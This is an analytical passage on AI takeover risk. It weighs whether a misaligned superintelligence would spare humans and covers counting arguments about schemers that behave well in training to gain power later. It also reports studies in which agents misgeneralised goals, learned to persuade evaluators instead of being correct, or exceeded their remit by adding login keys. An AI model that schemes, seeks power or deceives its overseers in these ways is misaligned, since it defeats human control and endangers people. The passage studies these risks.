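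The 2026 essay treats that second possibility as the crux. It replies that an AI with no rivals would still need to think hard forever to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats. This is probably true, but a paperclip maximiser would do that thinking to protect its paperclips. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor takes a position between the two sides, arguing that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fully determined by it.

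It may not matter much to people on Earth who is right, because the 2026 essay says its conclusion does not guarantee human-friendly values. An AI that wanted only more intelligence would want computers, sunlight to power them and perhaps seawater to cool them.

### Curiosity and the value of information

If the drives grew into human values, a good planner's behaviour should match what people care about. We can check this one value at a time, starting with curiosity.

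A planner values a fact by how much knowing it would improve the planner's decisions. The walker with the umbrella, for example, can expect a utility of 8 when the chance of rain is 30 percent. With a perfect forecast, the walker would go without the umbrella on dry days, for a utility of 10, and carry it only on wet days, for a utility of 8. The expected utility would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the forecast is worth 1.4. After the walk, the forecast is worth nothing because no decision depends on it.

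People are often curious about things they don't expect to use, like what killed the dinosaurs, how an abandoned novel would have ended, and whether a theorem with no known application is true. A paperclip maximiser would have little reason to study the dinosaurs, but it might study things that hardly any human would find interesting, such as how steel wire corrodes in ten million slightly different mixtures of gases.

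Early on, an AI's instrumental curiosity would be hard to tell apart from human curiosity. A young AI can't know which facts will turn out to be useful, so it has good reason to study nearly everything. Arbital adds that research is more useful when done early, because there are then more chances to use what is invented. Once the useful questions ran out, the AI would stop, while a person could go on to study whatever seemed beautiful.

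Researchers can also build curiosity into an AI as a goal of its own, but the result may not resemble human curiosity. Cannell notes that if an agent's goal is to control what it sees, a mirror will satisfy that goal very well, because each of the agent's movements changes the image. In a world of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would do the same.

### Boredom and the best time to stop exploring

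Boredom looks like another candidate for a universal value, because every agent has to choose between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. Geana, Wilson and colleagues suggest in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* that curiosity and boredom may signal the value of information in this kind of choice. Under the marginal value theorem, which comes from the study of foraging, an animal eating berries from a bush should move on when the bush yields no more per minute than the animal would average elsewhere, counting travel time.

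An animal that followed this rule would look bored as the bush emptied. But if the berries grew back as fast as it ate them, it would have no reason to leave. A person would probably want to eat something else within a week.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) distinguishes human boredom from a purely instrumental drive to explore. People don't tire of breathing or thinking, but they do tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if someone changes the colours slightly. They want a steady supply of new things for its own sake. He expects a paperclip maximiser to search for better methods only as long as searching helps it make more paperclips, then to use the best one repeatedly.

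A simple model shows how little searching might be worthwhile. Suppose a machine can test new methods, each equally likely to produce anything from 0 to 1 unit a day. Each test uses up one unit. If the machine's current best method produces z units a day, another test raises its daily output by (1 − z)²/2 on average. With N days left, the machine should stop testing once N(1 − z)²/2 is less than 1.

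| Days left | Output at which it stops testing | Average number of tests | Testing as a share of the most it could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 percent |
| 20,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.5 percent |
| 2 million | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.05 percent |

A longer future justifies more tests, but they take up a shrinking share of that future. After the last test, the machine repeats itself for the rest of the two million days. It would have to explore more if its surroundings kept changing, so an AI with rivals might go on innovating for a long time, while an AI that controlled its surroundings would have much less need to.

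### Friends, forests and their uses

An alliance and a friendship can look identical for years, because both involve keeping promises, sharing information and helping in a crisis. The difference appears when one side can no longer help the other. Suppose an engineer who has maintained an AI's machines for ten years loses the ability to work. A friend would visit and perhaps pay for a nurse. An AI that valued the engineer only as an ally would weigh the cost of the nurse against what it might gain, such as a reputation for loyalty, and it would gain nothing if nobody who mattered to its plans was watching.

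A second difference is that an ally is replaceable. If a stranger could do the engineer's job slightly better, a planner would replace the engineer at once, even if the engineer were in perfect health. Few people would replace a friend with a stranger who had the same virtues and was slightly more useful to them.

Training might make an AI dislike seeing its allies in trouble, as many people do. But as the reader with the turtle pointed out, helping is only one way to relieve the discomfort. People also look away, or persuade themselves that the sufferer doesn't matter. A designer who wanted the AI to help would have to rule out the other two responses.

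Valuing nature for its uses also differs from loving it. A planner that needs timber and clean water has reason to look after a forest. It might also protect unknown species, since their chemistry could be useful. But once it has recorded every organism's DNA and can make better materials and purify water more efficiently, it no longer has those reasons to keep the forest alive. People who love the forest would object that a record can't replace it.

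If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* observes that even keen conservationists might, if they could, rid nature of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. An AI with a drive somewhat like conservationism might likewise preserve humans but alter them to suit its other preferences.

### Why the gap grows with power

A weak agent has to take useful things in whatever form they come. If a forest is the only source of timber, anyone who wants timber has to tolerate the birds that live there. Better technology can change the agent's behaviour completely without changing its goals. It lets the agent get the timber without the birds, just as it would let an AI replace the people it had relied on.

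Something similar happened to humans. Sexual desire was a fairly reliable means of reproduction for millions of years. That changed within a few generations, once effective contraceptives let people satisfy the same desire without having children.

Having more plans to choose from can widen the gap even if the added plans are of the same kind. Suppose each possible plan has one score for its usefulness to an AI and another for its worth to people. Both scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they have a high correlation of 0.8. The AI picks the most useful plan.

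| Number of plans | Usefulness of the AI's choice | Worth of that plan to people | Worth of the plan people would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

As the number of plans grows, the gap between what people could have had and what they get rises from 0.3 to 1.0. But people also do better in absolute terms, so an imperfect match between drives and values isn't enough to cause a disaster.

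The result changes if the correlation falls as the AI becomes more capable. With a million plans, the AI's choice is worth 0 to people on average if there is no correlation, and −2.4 if the correlation is −0.5. The correlation could turn negative if the most useful plans were the ones that used up what people live on. Technology that separates the timber from the birds is a reason to expect the correlation to fall, though nobody knows how far.

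### If one value is missing

Suppose an AI acquired most human values from its drives, but not all of them. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that this could still ruin the future. An AI that had every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. One that valued feelings but not what they were about might fill the universe with minds that wrongly felt they had made discoveries or helped their friends. One that valued real discoveries but not experience might produce a world with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI lacking only the desire for novelty is unrealistic, because anyone skilled enough to get everything else right would probably get that right too.

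Whether value is fragile in this way depends on how the separate values combine. Suppose there are five values, and an AI divides 100 units of resources equally among the ones it has. The table compares an AI that has all five with one that lacks one.

| How the total depends on the resources each value gets | All five values | One missing |
|---|---|---|
| Add the amounts | 100 | 100 |
| Add their square roots | 22.4 | 20 |
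| Multiply the amounts | 3.2 million | 0 |

Yudkowsky claims that at least a few values behave as in the last row. Multiplying seems plausible for conscious experience, since music and friendship may well be worth nothing if nobody feels anything. It is less obvious for novelty. If a wonderful day were repeated a billion times, the first would still be wonderful, and it isn't clear that the others would be worthless to whoever lived through them, even though the repetition may be a terrible waste of a universe.

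An AI that lacks a human value might also produce what that value favors as a by-product. One reader of *On the fragility of values* remarks that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. Similarly, an AI that loved scientific discovery would create plenty of novelty without wanting novelty itself. This could well save some values, but by-products are least reliable when an agent is very efficient, just as a factory will stop making carbon dioxide if it can and would gain by doing so.

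*On the fragility of values* itself makes a more precise point. Let U be a utility function that includes everything people value, and let W be some stray goal whose score always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an AI maximises U + W and chooses outcome x, while the best outcome for people is y. Since the AI preferred x,

U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(y) + W(y), so U(x) ≥ U(y) − 1.

People therefore lose at most one unit, which is small if U runs into the thousands. Extra goals do little harm if they are small and the AI has all the human values. The danger is leaving something out of U at the start, and an AI that had picked up only curiosity and a liking for allies would be missing a great deal.

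In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that human values have changed over the centuries and will presumably go on changing. He argues that if any departure from today's values destroyed everything worthwhile, our descendants would be as great a threat as AI. Yudkowsky answers that he wants change, and hopes for a future full of beings he could hardly understand. But he thinks people can recognise a change as an improvement only by some standard they already have, so the new values need to grow out of the old ones.

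That answers the charge that he wants to freeze morality, but it doesn't show that values from another source would be worthless. According to the 2026 defence of Land, human values are fragile but value in general may not be, because minds quite unlike ours might still create understanding and beauty. *Value is Fragile* gives examples in which they wouldn't, but it doesn't establish how common such cases are.

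### A different history

This leaves open which means an AI would come to value as ends. Human values developed among mortal animals that lived in small groups, raised helpless children and depended on their neighbours. An AI in training has no children and no hunger. Its equivalents of food and friendship would be whatever regularly came before a reward, such as a high score, a finished task or an approving user. If it came to value those things for their own sake, its values would have formed in the same way as human values but would be different from them.

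The learning processes differ too. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost, and selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. He therefore thinks human evolution is a poor guide to how AI abilities will develop. He argues against the pessimistic prediction that those abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but his point also weakens the hopeful argument that AIs will acquire human-like values because humans acquired theirs from similar drives.

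AIs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, a connection to human history that the evolutionary comparison leaves out. This might bring their values closer to ours, but they might also copy the surface of human life without the parts that matter. Nate Soares imagines the second possibility in a parable in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. A system trained to predict text becomes superintelligent and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that have no audience. The puppets look vaguely human. The shows have novelty and complexity, since no two speeches are alike, and they satisfy drives that the system picked up in training.

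## Would a slight concern for humans be enough?

An AI whose values differed from ours could still care about people a little. That might be enough for it to spare Earth, since doing so would use only a very small share of a superintelligence's resources. Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree sharply about this, partly because an AI could care about people in ways that would do them no good.

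### The threshold

Let R be everything the AI could get if it ignored people, c the share of R that it gives up by sparing Earth, and k the value it places on Earth's survival. Let u(x) be its utility from having resources x. If it spares Earth, it gets u((1 − c)R) + k. If it doesn't, it gets u(R). It therefore spares Earth when

k > u(R) − u((1 − c)R).

Theorem 3 rests on this comparison between the gain from taking resources and the agent's concern for the region. For a patient AI, most of c comes from delay. Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by about a month, and that c is between a billionth and a trillionth. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the expanding universe, a month's delay would put about one part in 50 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, which is within Christiano's range.

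Suppose first that utility is proportional to resources, so that u(x) = x, where x is the number of stars. The AI then spares Earth only if k is greater than cR. About 10²¹ stars are within reach, and a 50-billionth of them is 20 billion, so the AI would have to value Earth more than 20 billion stars it could use for something else.

The result is very different with diminishing returns. If u(x) = ln(1 + x), each doubling of a large fortune adds about the same utility, so losing a share c lowers utility by about c, however rich the AI is. If u(x) = x/(1 + x), which stays below 1, the loss is about c/R and shrinks as the AI gets richer. The table shows how large k must be, as a multiple of the value the AI places on its first star, when c is one part in 50 billion.

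| Utility of x stars | With 10¹² stars in reach | With 10²¹ stars in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: x | 20 | 20 billion |
| Diminishing: ln(1 + x) | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Bounded: x/(1 + x) | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻³² |

The shape of an AI's utility function can matter far more than how strongly it cares about humans. This is the main point in a dispute that followed Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), where the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a tiny motivation could keep people alive. A reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and nothing makes you want variety, you fill your whole pantry with peaches rather than setting aside 1 percent of it for apples.

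Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader called this a human insensitivity to scale and said a superintelligence would be unlikely to share it, because it would interfere with many other abilities.

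An AI could be sensitive to scale and still behave as Greenblatt describes. It might consist of parts that each control a share of its resources, like parties in a coalition government. A part that cared only about people could then save Earth if its share was larger than c. But an agent with a single utility function that rises in proportion to resources has no such parts, and the objection about peaches is correct for it.

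### What 800 gigawatts would cover

How much the AI gives up also depends on what it has to provide. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would spare even the 800 gigawatts needed to keep eight billion people alive only if it cared about that outcome, or its consequences, more than about anything else it could do with that power.

That figure covers people's bodies but not the sunlight needed to grow their food. Very productive crops might turn 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them into food. An average wheat field, yielding about 3.5 tonnes per hectare, converts about 0.08 percent over a year.

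| What the figure covers | Power in terawatts | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.8 | 0.0005 percent |
| Human energy use today | 20 | 0.01 percent |
| Sunlight for very productive crops | 80 | 0.05 percent |
| Sunlight for average wheat fields | 1,000 | 0.6 percent |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 170,000 | 100 percent |

Including food raises the figure about a thousandfold, but only to three trillionths of the Sun's output, so it gives an AI little more reason to let people starve. But an AI that wanted only to keep people alive could house them in shelters, grow their food under lamps, and use the rest of the planet for itself.

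Redwood Research's notes rank the possibilities by how much the AI would give up. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most, though probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads (computer simulations of their brains) might take a trillionth. In each case, nearly all of the loss comes from delay, which the 800-gigawatt figure doesn't include.

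Whether a slight concern is enough also depends on timing. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight imagines an AI that would pay $1 for your survival. That might be enough while air and food are readily available. Once other machines are taking Earth apart, air and food become complicated to produce, and $1 no longer buys enough of them.

### Why would an AI care at all?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares writes about an AI that is completely indifferent to people and discusses slight concern only briefly, at the end. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it.

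Christiano replied that the main question was whether an AI would care slightly about humans. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people nearer 50 percent than 99 percent. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. When sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak preference for or against them outweighs the value of what they own.

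Their longer argument appears in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a 2024 collection of comments. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring whether weaker beings that already exist get what they want. He estimates that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less. He also argues that messy, complex preferences give kindness more chances to appear, and that competition would put little pressure on AIs to stop spending a trillionth of their resources on it.

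One might suspect that Christiano picked a trait because humans have it, then expected to find it everywhere. He answers that any species that built a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would kill them, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves. This is a good answer, but humans are still his only example.

Yudkowsky explains human kindness by about ten accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. On this view, as Christiano reports it, aliens have perhaps a 5 percent chance of being nice and AIs have almost none. Christiano thinks the list is a reason to expect more kindness from other minds than that. If ten unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have their own lists of such things, and the more items there are, the more their effects average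 out. In an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues from the same kind of detail that the specifics would differ in a very different mind, and that the result would probably not be something we would call nice.

The opposing argument that Christiano found most persuasive is that training could remove kindness from AIs, because developers keep training them as they become clever enough to notice when kindness doesn't benefit them. Evolution shaped humans while they were too simple to notice this. Christiano thinks AIs would lose their kindness only if it was a disadvantage in training, and chatbots usually do better by being kind to their users.

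Competition between AIs might also remove a slight concern for humans. Eli Tyre, in the same collection, expects AIs to build other AIs, and those best at seizing resources to produce the most successors. Over many generations, the concern could disappear unless the AIs learned to cooperate first. Greenblatt replied that an AI could put off acting on its concern, pursue power as hard as its rivals did, and help people later. That would work only if people survived until then. If an all-out race boiled the oceans, saving them might require huge shelters, and an AI for which humans were only a billionth of what it cared about might not devote enough resources to build them.

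### Greenblatt's estimates

Redwood Research's notes give rough probabilities based on these considerations, assuming that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that such AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from possible deals with aliens or simulators. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would fail. The chance that such a motivation exists and works is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent.

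He describes three ways it could fail. The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would lower its utility by 1 percent instead of a 50-billionth. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to coordinate. Or the AI might never get round to saving people, just as human organisations rarely carry out tiny, cheap projects unrelated to their other work.

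Slight concern would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself. If killing most people raised the AI's chance of success by one percentage point, the AI would hold back only if it valued their lives at more than 1 percent of everything it hoped to gain. That is ten million times the value an AI would place on their lives if it valued them at a billionth of that gain. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent, taking into account deaths of this kind and some chance that AIs would want to harm people. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die on average, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

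These figures are personal judgements, and others using the same reasoning reach very different ones. A reader of Redwood Research's post gave at most a 15 percent chance that the AI would have even a slight reason to keep people around, and only a 1 percent chance that this reason would come from preferences acquired in training. The reader argued that if developers had reliably made an AI care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a problem for Greenblatt, because a takeover is evidence that training went badly. But training could fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it with some concern for people.

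Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 to about 35 percent. He gave only a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. His hopes therefore rest more on deals with outside parties than on kindness. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* likewise bases its case on aliens and simulators.

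### Caring in the right way

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that having a slight preference about humans is different from having all human values at a very low weight. An AI with all our values at that weight might eventually satisfy its other desires and then use what was left to do something wonderful for us. But an AI can act nicely 95 percent of the time for many reasons, and most of them don't involve having 95 percent of our values, or even a billionth of them.

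They ask us to suppose that an AI really does spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They then list ways this could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish within an energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, and most of them ruin their lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It builds a small world that satisfies spite and vengeance as fully as love.
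- It holds humanity for ever to the values of the 2020s.
- It lets people change, but steers the changes to suit its own odd tastes.
- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.
- It copies everyone's brain into a simulation, where the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that in reality an AI would never start down this path. They also argue that an AI's preferences affect one another. Suppose an AI values people being alive at 10 and an absence of quarrels at 3. Leaving people alone scores 10, but altering their minds so that they never quarrel scores 13, so the AI alters them. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would make no difference, because the altered people are still alive. The AI would leave their minds alone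 only if it valued doing so at more than 3.

Soares thinks human kindness has the same flaw. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, he says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend it helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano replies that ordinary people who want to help someone will stop if that person strongly objects. A helper can find out that others don't want to die without a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

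That reply deals with several items on the list, since people would object to being altered or kept apart, but it doesn't deal with harm that people agree to. Soares imagines creatures that approve of every step and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, like teenagers with the power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. The exchange led him to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep people and warp them in some way it preferred, instead of killing them.

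In most of the book's examples, people stay alive, at least for a while. The argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt that people would live well under such an AI than to doubt that they would survive.

A simpler kind of concern might also be easier to achieve. Vladimir Nesov suggests that a first approximation to kindness is to give people some resources and let them live as they choose, without interfering. The AI would not need to understand their wishes. But non-interference isn't quite enough if the AI is also using the Sun, because it can harm people without touching them, just as draining a lake harms the fish. The AI would have to know which parts of their surroundings people depend on, and either preserve or replace them.

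### Would human writing supply the right concept?

A system trained on enormous amounts of human writing has often encountered the difference between helping people and remaking them, so "the right way" is a less obscure target for it than for an AI with randomly drawn goals. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training data would contain the concept. But they doubt that an AI would come to want things just because it had read about them, a tendency they suspect is a human quirk connected with peer pressure. They add that an AI with this tendency would care about Hell as much as Heaven unless it also had some bias towards what people speak well of.

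Training on human writing biases a model toward kindness, at least in behaviour. Roger Dearnaley points out that a model trained to predict human text reproduces roughly the range of kindness found in that text, and that developers then train it further to be helpful and harmless. He expects an AI built on such a model to be about as kind as humans by default, though later training could change this a great deal. One reply was that people's kind behaviour usually comes from kind motives, while a model could produce the same words by a quite different process.

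Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that a slight concern for humans would last even if an AI began with it. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, he compares people today with their ancestors, who might have been shocked that later generations did nothing for the gods. People stopped because their understanding of the world changed and no longer included gods, not because they decided to be cruel. Ideas like "existing", "weak" and "preference" might likewise stop making sense to a superintelligence, which might end up caring about some idealised human instead of the actual ones.

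Greenblatt finds it implausible that humans would reason themselves into ending human lives against people's wishes, however long they reflected. The comparison with gods is also weaker than it looks, since people stopped serving gods because they concluded that gods don't exist, whereas a superintelligence would know that humans exist. Habryka's worry is more convincing for words like "preference", because people often don't know what they want, and an AI would have to decide what counted as respecting their preferences.

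Training on human writing is therefore some reason to expect an AI to have the right kind of concern for humans, but not enough to rely on. It is no reason to expect that concern from an AI with random goals, which could understand kindness perfectly and have no interest in being kind.

### Staying alive without having a say

Some of the disagreement over numbers is about what counts as dying. In Redwood Research's figures, people count as dead if an AI alters them drastically without their informed consent, or uploads them when they wouldn't accept uploading even on reflection. It can also be unclear whether people have really consented. An AI might offer them a choice between a cramped shelter and a simulated life a thousand times richer, and most might choose the simulation. Greenblatt's readers couldn't agree whether that would be survival.

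People also care about different outcomes. Carl Shulman, who agreed with Christiano almost entirely, argued in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought that if survival is reasonably likely, telling them they will almost certainly die would be misleading. Soares answered that he was mainly concerned with making the future of the universe wonderful, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether people end up dead or in an alien zoo.

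Survival without power could be pleasant. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence decides to keep humanity at all, it has no reason to do a bad job of it within the resources it sets aside. The essay adds that physics governs everything people do without forcing their will, and that a superintelligence could perhaps run the world in a similar way. This is reasonable if the AI wants what is good for people. If it wants something slightly different, it will provide that just as skilfully, and people will be unable to correct it.

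Slight concern also could not give people much of the future. Keeping them alive might require the AI to give up a billionth of what it could have, but letting them decide what happens to half the reachable universe would require it to give up half, or 500 million times as much.

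## Do AI systems made by training behave as the argument predicts?

Developers make an AI system by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The training procedure changes those numbers step by step so that the network scores better on its training examples. Developers neither write a goal into the network nor pick one at random, so the results about random agents apply to real systems only to the extent that training resembles a random draw. The usual reason for thinking that it does is a counting argument.

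### Counting the goals that fit

Many different goals would lead an AI to do well in training, and only a few of them are what its developers intended. According to the argument, training will therefore probably produce one of the others. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applies this to "schemers", AIs that behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. A schemer can have almost any goal, because scoring well in training is its best route to achieving it, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific goal to score well. In some sense, then, there are more possible schemers than honest AIs.

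Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove something false. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems, out of 100 million possible problems with 19,999 possible answers. If a complete table of answers were picked at random from all those that get the 992 problems right, it would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of answering any other problem correctly. By this reasoning, the network should fail at almost all new problems, but in practice such networks learn to solve them.

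Some networks do score almost perfectly in training but little better than chance on anything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found examples by rewarding networks for failing on new cases. These examples lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training still reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new cases.

Counting the possible goals gives a probability only if they are all equally likely. Suppose n unintended goals fit the training, and training favours the intended goal over each of them by a factor of w. The chance of getting the intended goal is then w/(w + n). If w is 10,000, that chance is 91 percent with 999 unintended goals and 1 percent with 999,999. The chance depends on both n and w, and nobody knows how to measure w for a goal like "care about people".

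Some readers of Belrose and Pope answered that a sensible counting argument gives more weight to simple networks rather than treating all networks as equally likely. That weighting is also why it predicts that networks will learn to add. One of these readers argued that schemers could be numerous among simple networks too, because "pursue whatever is written in this slot" is a short specification and the slot could hold many different goals. The same reader conceded that scheming takes extra computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that this counts somewhat against scheming.

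A more important difference between the two cases seems to be that a network which has only memorised its examples fails on new problems, while a schemer would answer them correctly as part of its plan. Success on unseen arithmetic is therefore strong evidence against memorising but much weaker evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, though they are right that counting alone can't justify a high figure either.

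They also doubt that a trained AI would have a single goal that it pursues everywhere. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit, according to a program trained on past cases. If the system searched through more plans, it would find ones that fool the scoring program, such as having the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. This is a good reason not to assume that every trained system tries to maximise a goal across the whole world, although a system like this one would still fail its patients.

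### Where training leaves the goal open

Belrose and Pope think training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to meet. They compare this to frogs, which snap at flies and would also snap at other small black dots. Natural selection did not have to favor frogs that pursue flies over frogs that pursue dots, because the dots in a pond are usually flies. But a superintelligence could change its environment and so meet situations that its training did not cover.

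The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical scores in training, so training did not favor either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes the general result that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, the agent may learn the wrong one and pursue it competently elsewhere.

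According to one of Belrose and Pope's readers, moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem in the coin game. Many odd rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin. So training can work without ruling out every unintended goal individually, as long as it includes some cases where the intended goal and its likely alternatives lead to different actions. Designers have to think of those cases first.

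The most important situation in which to test a superintelligence is one where it could take everything without risk to itself. Developers can't create that situation, and a clever AI might recognise a simulated one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods tested on AIs too weak to take over may therefore fail on the first one that can. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that they don't make clear why there should be such a sharp divide between the two. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AIs could help to test the next. Kraus adds that evolution, unlike AI training, had no engineers who could pause it, try clever test cases and change course.

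Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat the problem as statistical. They split what developers want into many specific requirements, train an AI on some of them, and ask whether success carries over to the others. Independent tests can then give rigorous evidence about the kinds of requirement that the collection represents. For instance, an AI that passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests probably fails fewer than one in 1,000 tests of the same kind. This figure does not apply to other kinds of test, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua regard when learning extends to unseen requirements as an open problem.

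*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a change of equipment can matter as much to a language model's behaviour as a change of situation. Language models learn good behaviour mostly as chatbots, but are then used as agents with tools and access to other computers. A model that gives good answers in conversation may not behave well when it can use a command line.

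Sometimes training clearly favours the wrong thing. In another experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Counting possible goals doesn't help explain this result, because the scores themselves rewarded persuasion. Errors like this are not random, so the theorems about random goals don't describe them. They might be easier to predict than random errors, but more training of the same kind would make them worse.

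### How large would the errors be?

Thorstad accepts that training will produce some wrong goals but asks why they should be wrong enough to threaten humanity. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two errors that would be large enough. An AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so much that this harm hardly counted. In the region model, the first error makes Δu too small, and the second makes the gain elsewhere too large.

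Thorstad thinks the known failures are nothing like what the argument predicts. An agent rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys even when they were plentiful. These were simple programs in toy worlds, and Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

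Thorstad also tested a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. He gave the goal to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He concludes that an AI that can understand what people mean is unlikely to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm.

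This is good evidence that a language model understands the intended goal, which the tomato-watering agent did not. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do, because a model could understand an objection and still not act on it. GPT-4o was also only answering a question and had no laboratory to use.

The error in the green tea example is also unusually mild, because the AI has every human value and one of them is slightly too strong. That does little harm, as the earlier inequality for a stray goal showed. An AI that lacked a value altogether could do more harm, and training could leave a value out simply because no example depended on it. Thorstad is right that more argument is needed to get from ordinary training errors to disregard for humanity, but that requirement is broad, and researchers can partly measure how large the errors are.

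### Giving an agent more access than it needs

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models look after a Linux computer. Each model did ten chores, such as setting up remote login or finding the process that was using the most computing time. It repeated each chore ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 runs in total across the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, then read the records and flagged anything a model did beyond what the job required, such as adding its own login key.

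The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 percent, as power-seeking. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those, leaving 40, or 1.43 percent. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, because it could see the names of later tasks and started on them before anyone asked. The true rates could be higher, because the reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed and assumed the rest were harmless.

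The average for resource acquisition was 0.87 percent before any correction. The category includes hoarding, collecting unneeded data and scanning a network, so even this small figure includes acts much milder than taking over someone's computers. The figure is also unreliable, because GPT-5 mini scored 3.7 percent for resource acquisition but only 0.8 percent for power-seeking overall, which makes sense only if the two scores came from different judgements of the same records.

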